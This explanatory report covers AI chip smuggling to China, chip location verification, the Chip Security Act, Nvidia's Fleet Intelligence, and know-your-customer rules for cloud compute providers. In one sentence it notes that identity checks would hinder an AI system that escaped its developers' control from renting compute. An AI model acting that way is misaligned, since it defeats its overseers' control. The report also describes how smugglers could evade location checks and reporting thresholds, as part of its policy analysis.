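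Huang's formal position was that the government sets export policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. That is legally true, but it leaves out the meetings with Trump that came before the H20 and H200 decisions. When Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Huang why he wanted to sell to China at all, he replied that older American chips should be able to compete abroad if the government permits it. She called this "totally unacceptable". The White House told Newsweek that its policy had been very consistent and that America's most advanced chips were for American companies. It has not allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China, but its policy on the H20 was less consistent, since it banned the chip and allowed it again three months later.

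Congress can also put pressure on Nvidia and the officials who regulate it. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records, and the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December. Lawmakers have criticised Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, because the administration refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to its trade blacklist. In November White House officials were discussing whether to push him out, two people told Reuters. Nvidia has responded by creating the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee of independent directors on national security and export controls.

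Warren brought up AI policy more broadly in her opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She called for an end to the unlimited development of AI and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She then set the issue aside, arguing that whatever people think about regulating AI, nobody wants the Chinese military to use American technology against the United States. Huang's written statement mentions AI safety once, as a reason to allow open models.

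Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to customers with links to China's military. Huang answered that those customers were not his, and that knowing who finally uses a chip was "a real problem for the world, for us". Nvidia sells mostly to computer makers. They sell to data centres, which may rent the chips to anybody. A licence controls only the first step unless someone can find out where the chips went afterwards.

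## Tracking chips after they are sold

In late November 2026, reporters found signs that a Shanghai data centre held a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government has never let Nvidia sell to China. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) connected the site to the businesswoman at the centre of the Huang scandal. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, replied that it was a sample shipped to Malaysia under licence in late 2025. How it got from Malaysia to Shanghai is unconfirmed (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). If Gigabyte is right, licensing the export did not stop the rack from reaching China.

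A licence binds the exporter and the buyer it names. BIS can punish a company that has American assets or needs American supplies, but it has little power over a new firm set up to place one order, and none over a dealer in China, where selling the chips is legal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rely on someone being able to check who is using a chip after the sale and notice when it passes through a third country, but they provide no way of doing either.

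BIS also has few people to look for smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) compared BIS's enforcement budget of $55 million a year with the likely profits from three smuggling deals that journalists had uncovered, about $140 million (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025).

### How many chips have reached China?

CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Two years later, in the think tank's second study, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, though the figure could have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. They built a model from press reports of known deals and compared its results with listings on Chinese websites. The 132 listings they found implied a stock of around 100,000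 H100s, if the sellers were telling the truth.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most careful estimate so far, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from chips leaving the legal supply chain and from chips sold in China, because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

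- From the supply side, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for cases nobody had discovered. The result was about 530,000.
- From the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added something for companies that arrange their own imports. The result was about 700,000.

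The weak point is Epoch AI's assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, and based the assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the allegations. One is Megaspeed. In the other, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and their indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of those to China.

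An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the CNAS one. The three estimates share much of their evidence and some of their assumptions, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as shipment through a third port, but this one is very large.

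The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to up to 1.5 million chips. The SemiAnalysis figure is based on the firm's own data and may include chips that arrived in 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's.

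Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and about a third of China's. The phrase is a fair description of Nvidia's business, but the figure for China is the relevant one for export controls.

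### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, is nominally a Singapore company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. It rented computing to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that this was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. It is uncertain whether Megaspeed met that condition, because Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security.

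The smuggling allegation is separate, and the evidence for it is thinner. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, which left 50,000 missing. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia hasn't said how many it found there. If most of the missing 50,000 were in the warehouses, Megaspeed had left more than a third of its chips unused. That is possible if it was waiting for space, but it would be expensive for a company that makes its money by renting out chips. Huang was more guarded in his written statement to the Senate in December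 2026. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent reports raised further questions and Nvidia was still investigating.

The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to American authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist only in late November 2026, 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"*. Nobody has proved in court that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China. But three years after the first sales, the manufacturer, the customer and two governments could not agree in public on where 50,000 chips had been, which is a problem even if none were smuggled.

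### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

Grunewald and Fist proposed that chips should be able to prove where they are, or at least where they are not. The usual method verifies location by signal delay, which works because no signal travels faster than light.

1. The chipmaker stores a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key, which lets others check the chip's signature without knowing the secret.
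2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer beforehand.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of light, is the greatest distance the chip can be from the server.

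Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because light in a fibre-optic cable moves at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables take detours, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. But the server should still use the full speed of light, since that is the only limit a cheat can't beat with a better connection.

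If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, because a signal can't travel there and back that quickly. A chip in a data centre in nearby Malaysia should pass easily. The test is harder to use in northern Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would have to receive a reply in under a millisecond to rule out China, and an ordinary network may be too slow for that even when the chip is where it should be.

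A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little, because the network could be congested or the chip could be in Shenzhen. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or smuggled, but its last known owner can then be asked to explain. The method also assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key, since anyone who had it could reply in the chip's place from anywhere.

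Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. Megaspeed's servers in Malaysia would have passed one while Alibaba was renting them.

The two older ways of checking have different faults:

| Check | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | The chip is within a certain distance, as often as anyone asks | Needs servers nearby and a chip that is connected and answering |
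| Inspection | The machines are in the building on the day of the visit | Costs time and staff, and the owner can prepare |
| Company attestation | A named person has vouched for the location | A smuggler will sign anything |

Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee that some smugglers had fooled inspectors by disguising other machines as the missing ones when they knew a visit was coming. Inspectors are harder to fool if they test the machines as well as count them. A signed reply from each chip would be one such test, so inspections and signed replies work better together. Attestations are the weakest evidence of location, but a false one is a clear lie that a prosecutor can charge.

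### The Chip Security Act and the argument about feasibility

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms that detect smuggling. The bill as drafted allows three ways of tracking location: facility inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chip itself, which would have to report its location when it came online. This summary is from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. If attestations alone were enough to comply, the law would do little to stop a careful smuggler.

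The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, Foster, who designed chips when he was a particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review that people at Nvidia had said otherwise in private. He said they never put anything in writing, but when the technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this."

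This is one man's memory of unrecorded conversations, and he is a sponsor of the bill. Nvidia didn't answer the magazine's request for comment. But the sponsor had said much the same in 2025, when he told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters consulted agreed. The association has a better case on "untested" than on "infeasible", because timing a signal is simple but nobody has yet shown that it works across hundreds of thousands of chips when some owners are trying to defeat it.

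The bill is still awaiting inclusion in the annual defence act, and Foster is planning a tougher one for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would verify that licence before the chip could connect.

### Fleet Intelligence

By December 2025 Nvidia had built much of what the bill asks for. Szkutak (2025), in *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*, relayed a Reuters report that the company had software that could tell which country a chip was in, partly from communication delays between servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it would not find many smugglers. Nvidia described the product, Fleet Intelligence, as a service for monitoring the health and inventory of a data centre's chips. The Decoder, in *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, expected it to come first to the Blackwell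 generation.

On 30 November 2026, a week after Huang's return and a day before House members were due to question him, Nvidia made the software compulsory for all "neoclouds" outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also promised to apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide and to keep visiting customers' sites. Its new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

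Nvidia's decision makes it hard for the industry to keep arguing that tracking can't be done, but it doesn't make the Chip Security Act redundant. Fleet Intelligence covered a little over 100,000 chips at the time, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and Megaspeed alone had imported more than that. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it would miss many of the obscure trading firms in the known cases. Nvidia also collects the data and decides what counts as suspicious, and it could relax the requirement once Congress loses interest.

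Nvidia could have spotted some of the alleged cases without tracking. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. Before the first delivery, the seller could have worked out that running them would take more than 100 megawatts, in a country whose data centres have a few hundred megawatts in total.

### What the researchers wanted to check

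People worried about AI catastrophe were designing on-chip checks well before Congress took an interest in smuggling. One example is Yonadav Shavit's 2023 plan for inspecting training runs. Ansari describes a later proposal by James Petrie, in which thousands of tiny circuits on each chip hold an allowance of computing that runs down with use. Once the allowance was gone, the chip would need a new licence to continue. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Onni Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, thought leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become common enough to be useful.

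Location verification requires much less of the hardware, and some members of the same community promoted it. CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with roots in effective altruism, jointly produced Grunewald and Fist's study. IAPS had already studied the prospect of large-scale smuggling in *AI Chip Smuggling into China*. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist recommended that BIS grant export licences on the condition that foreign buyers periodically prove their chips are not in China. They thought BIS could start this through ordinary licensing, without waiting for Congress.

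Their stated aim was to protect American national security, which changed the purpose of the check. Shavit wanted to know what a chip had been doing, whoever owned it, while a location check shows only where the chip is and applies only to owners outside the United States. If an American company trained a reckless model in Texas on 100,000 chips, neither Nvidia's new requirement nor the licence condition that Grunewald and Fist proposed would apply.

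The narrower aim of stopping smugglers is politically easier. The Chip Security Act won every vote cast in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and a bill about training runs seems unlikely to do the same. Tracking exported chips might also help the wider plans, since the location records would supply part of the register that Shavit's inspectors would need. But those records would belong to Nvidia or the US government, and other countries might not trust either of them to run an international inspection system, so treaty proposals have to address that problem separately.

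### Shutdown, security and trust

Chinese officials objected to tracking before any law required it. When they summoned Nvidia in July 2025, they cited unnamed American experts and claimed that the company had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denies having a kill switch, and a location check doesn't need one, because a chip can sign a random number for a server without giving the server any control over the chip.

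The suspicion has some basis, however. Foster originally planned in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and his bill for 2027 returns to that idea. A customer in Malaysia or the Emirates who accepts a tracker today could reasonably ask whether next year's version will include an off-switch, and whether a future American president might use it in a trade dispute. The US government's reversals on H20 exports have probably added to these doubts.

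An off-switch is also a much bigger security risk than a tracker, because anyone who hijacked it could shut down a hospital or bank that relied on the chips. A location check still carries some risk, because its software needs access to the server and anyone who broke into the central records would have a map of the world's AI data centres. Designers can limit this risk by having the chip reveal only a distance, although Fleet Intelligence also collects other server data.

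For buyers outside China, the industry groups' warning about lost trust in American technology seems exaggerated for now, because Huawei is struggling to supply the Chinese market and AMD, Google and Amazon are subject to American law. The warning could become more convincing if Chinese chips improve. Nvidia itself evidently decided in November that the risk of losing some customers was worth taking.

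### The three questions

Smugglers can evade location checks by keeping chips offline or out of reach of the server, but that makes the chips less convenient to run and leaves a gap in the records that leads back to the last buyer. The checks do nothing about chips already in China, and a Chinese company that rents computing abroad doesn't need to evade them.

BIS can probably require location checks through its licences, and the Chip Security Act would oblige it to set up some form of tracking. Information on where chips are comes from Nvidia's software and from inspecting buildings in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, whose governments decide whether American officials may enter and count the chips. Until November 2026, Nvidia had mostly chosen not to ask its customers for this information.

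Every party in Washington now says the purpose of tracking is to keep restricted chips out of China. Nvidia has another reason to track chips, because it may be allowed to keep customers it can vouch for.

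## Identity checks and reporting by cloud providers

A company that rents out chips is better placed than the chipmaker to know who uses them, because it signs contracts with customers and bills them. In 2023, two researchers proposed that the US government require such companies to check and report their largest customers, partly to monitor dangerous AI development at home. In November 2026, the government introduced a narrower rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad.

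### An idea from banking

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones, which makes it harder for criminals to launder money. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar checks for companies that provide large amounts of compute. The scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount that went into GPT-4 and reviewing it regularly.
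2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already counts for billing, and converts them into operations.
3. It gets a warning when a customer reaches, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It then checks the company's registration and directors, finds out who owns or controls it, and asks what the compute is for.
4. It reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile, for example because nobody can tell where their money comes from, or because they want far more compute than today's leading models need.
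5. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the checks, the provider cuts it off.

An H100 running at full speed does about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25, so the threshold would be about 5.6 million chip-hours. A customer renting 10,000 H100s would trigger the warnings after 12 and 19 days and reach the threshold after 23. Chips run well below full speed in real training, and customers also use them for experiments, so this method would flag customers too early rather than too late. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold and the rest use far more. Anyone ordering thousands of chips already has to talk to the provider's sales team.

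Proponents of identity checks and reporting wanted to close a gap in the export controls and to show the government who was building the most capable models, American companies included. They also mentioned that if every large customer had to be a real legal entity, an AI system that escaped its developers' control would find it harder to rent computers for itself.

American regulators failed to enforce the banking rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then started splitting up large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could similarly avoid reporting by splitting a model's training between cloud providers. Providers could catch this by comparing their customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim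 suggested official guidance on the antitrust restrictions, and a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others.

They advised against banning Chinese customers altogether, since a provider can end a rental at any time if it becomes a concern. They also feared that American cloud providers would lose business under a ban and that China would put all its effort into its own computing. They proposed requiring a licence only above the threshold, and only for companies already on BIS's blacklist.

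### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded this into a general plan in which compute providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, a cloud provider protects its customers' models from theft with guarded buildings, firewalls and barriers between one customer's machines and another's. Heim and colleagues think the usual measures are good enough against opportunists but almost certainly not against government hackers. As a record keeper, the provider stores information on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer.

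Verifying takes more effort because the provider has to test what customers say. If a developer claims to be training several models that are each too small to report, the provider can check whether the pattern of use fits that claim or looks more like one big model. A provider acting as an enforcer slows down or cuts off a customer who breaks the rules, or refuses to start a large training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

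Cloud providers can easily close an account on a technical level, and they regularly do. But they cannot currently identify and stop a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. The legal gap was bigger, because in 2024 no explicit US legal authority required providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might later misuse, and no such authority existed at all for domestic customers.

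### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues based their account of providers' information on privacy policies, public data and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
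| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| Code, training data, the model itself | No | The provider normally can't look |

A provider can use the information in the middle rows to tell what kind of work a customer is doing. In a typical large training run of 2024, tens of thousands of chips ran steadily and exchanged data in regular patterns, with little outside traffic. A company serving a finished model to the public, by contrast, receives requests and sends answers all day.

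Software can learn to tell such patterns apart. In one test on more than 3,000 workloads, it identified which of ten types of AI model was running with 95% accuracy. But researchers ran most of the workloads in these studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even a small error rate can also produce more false alarms than real cases when reportable jobs are rare. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would send the regulator about 50 false alarms along with the ten real cases.

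The computing patterns of training also change. Developers now do much of their training by having a model write huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. This probably looks more like serving customers than training did in 2024. Power readings alone are even less specific. Ansari notes that they can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would mislead.

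None of this shows whether a model is dangerous, what data went into it or whether the developer tested it. Heim and colleagues hope "confidential computing" will help. Some chips have a sealed area that can run a program and sign a statement about it while hiding everything else. A customer could use this to prove it had run a particular safety test without showing the provider its model. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

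A cloud provider's business records can help it check a report of misuse, but they may not alert it to the misuse beforehand. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had not read the customer's content and had relied on its own records, such as how much storage the customer was using in the Netherlands. The records supported the Guardian's account once Microsoft knew what to look for, but they had not led Microsoft to act before the Guardian's report.

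Checks on people who use finished models would be harder still. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that training customers are few and sign up for long jobs, while a popular model receives a great many small requests, often from other software. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on people's privacy. And anyone can run an openly published model on their own machines, without a cloud provider.

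### From Microsoft's blueprint to a stalled rule

Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks before Egan and Heim did. Its May 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*, also proposed that the most capable models run only in licensed data centres. Microsoft owns many of the data centres that would qualify, so the plan suited its business as well as its stated concern for safety. Egan and Heim welcomed Microsoft's support but wanted the government to bring in outside experts so that the industry would not run the scheme itself.

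President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to write rules for identity checks by cloud providers. It also required developers to report very large training runs. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the idea of identity checks to an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets, and the government wanted to identify them.

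BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, the rule proposed in January 2024, combined the two orders. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify every foreign customer, however small, and report any deal that could result in a foreigner training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have had to report if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that a deal could have this result, and deliberately not looking would have been no excuse.

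By Egan and Heim's standards, the proposal was both too broad and too narrow, because it covered a student in Portugal renting one server but no American company, whatever that company was training. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had different objections. It said that the definition of a cloud product had no coherent scope, that the rule gave too little guidance on what identity programme would be acceptable, and that the rule did not account for which companies have access to customers' information.

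The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the proposal as still being processed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting AI training. The identity checks were still based on Trump's 2021 order, so the proposal could come back.

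California came closer to the original safety idea. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, with backing from the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risk. The bill's rules on clouds covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s by their 16-bit speed. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

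- record who the customer was, how it was paying and what its business purpose was
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses the customer connected from, with dates and times
- keep records of these checks for seven years and show them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

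The duties would have applied to customers of any nationality, including OpenAI and Anthropic when they rented clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models and could give people a false sense of security. He did not specifically reject customer checks, but SB 53, the narrower AI law he signed a year later, left them out.

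### The rule of 19 November 2026

Federal officials returned to the issue of checking cloud customers through export controls. Under the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, cloud providers would have been expected to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A year later BIS required H200 licence applicants to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Both measures applied only to particular exports, so a Malaysian company that already had its chips could generally rent them to a Chinese developer without seeking permission.

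BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider ships nothing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips instead. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Officials decide applications case by case.

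Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

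The rule therefore gives BIS influence over foreign clouds outside its direct authority. A Malaysian cloud has to find out who owns its customers if it wants to keep buying Nvidia chips. The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent and the seller reports the deal. The exception gives the big American clouds an advantage over local ones.

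Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next, are exempt. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. The exemption would benefit ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but it could be hard to enforce because the same chips can switch between recommending videos and training a language model. A provider would have to tell the two uses apart with the imperfect methods that Heim and colleagues describe.

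The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, and the sources might have reasons to exaggerate. It is also a worst case, because BIS may grant some licences and a company could rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would work well for running a large model, though poorly for training one.

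Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access directly, rather than through the chips. The House passed it by 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and lawmakers were still pushing for legislation in November 2026. A law would be harder for the next president to withdraw than a BIS rule. It could also cover a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States. The November rule seems not to reach such rentals, because its licences are for chips that go abroad or change use there. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so a clearer law might also help BIS in court.

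### How far the rule is from the original proposal

| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Anyone, including American developers | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country |
| Trigger | Total operations, starting at about GPT-4's level | Computing capacity above about 760 H100s |
| What follows | Identity checks, then a report if the customer looks risky | The data centre or its supplier needs a licence |
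| Stated purpose | Seeing who builds the most capable models, and closing a gap in export controls | Denying rivals compute for military and intelligence uses |

The trigger is very low by the standards of leading developers. At a realistic speed, 760 H100s would take about two years to train a model of GPT-4's size. DeepSeek used nearly three times as many chips to train V3. The limit doesn't apply to American companies, so this rule doesn't require OpenAI's cloud providers to ask what it is doing with their chips.

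BIS's examples of the threat include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, some of which also worry safety advocates. But safety advocates proposed customer checks because a dangerous model might come from anywhere, whereas this rule is based on the assumption that the danger depends on where the customer has its headquarters. The rule also weakens an advantage Egan and Heim saw in renting, which is that providers can see how much computing power their customers use. If Chinese developers move from foreign clouds to Huawei's chips at home, no provider outside China will see how much they use.

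### What the clouds want

The biggest AI developers are among the clouds' best customers, and several clouds also own part of the developers they would have to check. The companies' announcements and press reports gave these terms in 2024 and 2025:

| Cloud | Investment | Supply contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic | $250 billion from OpenAI; $30 billion from Anthropic |
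| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic | $38 billion from OpenAI |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic | Up to a million TPUs for Anthropic |
| Oracle | None reported | About $300 billion from OpenAI |

In 2024, Heim and colleagues warned that a cloud provider and a developer with close ties both gain from fast progress and so have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They recommended outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on the partnerships. Federal Trade Commission staff studied such partnerships and reported in January 2025 that the partnerships gave cloud providers sensitive information about the developers and required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud.

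Google, Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models. Identity checks don't help when the customer is part of the same company, so both papers proposed that the rules also cover in-house computing. A cloud provider that competes with its customers might also investigate them too readily. Anthropic, for example, might not want Google to decide whether its training run looked suspicious, or to learn how large it was.

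Privacy law is less of an obstacle than cloud providers sometimes suggest, at least for checks on large companies. Europe's data protection law mainly protects individuals, not companies that rent 50,000 chips. Customers' trust is a bigger obstacle, because a foreign customer may reasonably fear that its data will reach the US government. The European Court of Justice struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they failed to protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues also mention that in 2022 Microsoft had to give American intelligence agencies access to more than 42,000 accounts. Cloud providers need to avoid looking like informers, and many promise customers that they will not look at their data.

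### Who depends on whom

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that safety is central to their purpose, and both need other companies' data centres to operate. Their size gives them some bargaining power with cloud providers. Anthropic works with Amazon on the design of its chips, and both developers use several clouds so that they don't depend on any single provider. But they bargain over price, capacity and delivery dates. There is no public record of either persuading a cloud provider to turn away another developer for being careless.

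A developer can't always make its cloud provider follow their shared safety rules either. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to approve major releases of their models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with GPT-4 in India before the board approved it. Microsoft denied this at first and later confirmed it.

Cloud providers also depend on the developers, which discourages enforcement. If Microsoft stopped OpenAI's training over a safety concern, it would damage an investment worth about $135 billion and risk a contract worth nearly twice that. OpenAI would probably move what it could to Oracle or Amazon. So the customers that Egan and Heim most wanted checked are the ones a cloud provider can least afford to lose. A provider would probably refuse them only if a government ordered every provider to do the same.

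### The three questions

A rich developer can avoid cloud providers by buying chips and building its own data centre, as SpaceX and Meta have done. Customers can also move to a country with weaker checks. Heim and colleagues propose a club of countries that agree on the same checks and sell advanced chips only to one another's data centres, much as access to American banks depends on following international rules against money laundering. In the November rule, BIS takes a first step towards this by warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The club would lose its leverage if Huawei had enough good chips to sell abroad.

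The president can use emergency powers to regulate how American clouds serve foreign customers, and BIS can put conditions on foreign clouds by controlling their chip supply. Neither power covers American clouds' service to domestic customers, so Congress or a state would have to pass a law to regulate it. Yet American clouds know their large domestic customers well, while a data centre in Johor may know who its customer is only from what a shell company tells it.

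It is also unclear who in the government is making these decisions. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS may have wanted to distance itself from the rule, or the White House may have wanted to show that it had taken over from Lutnick's department.

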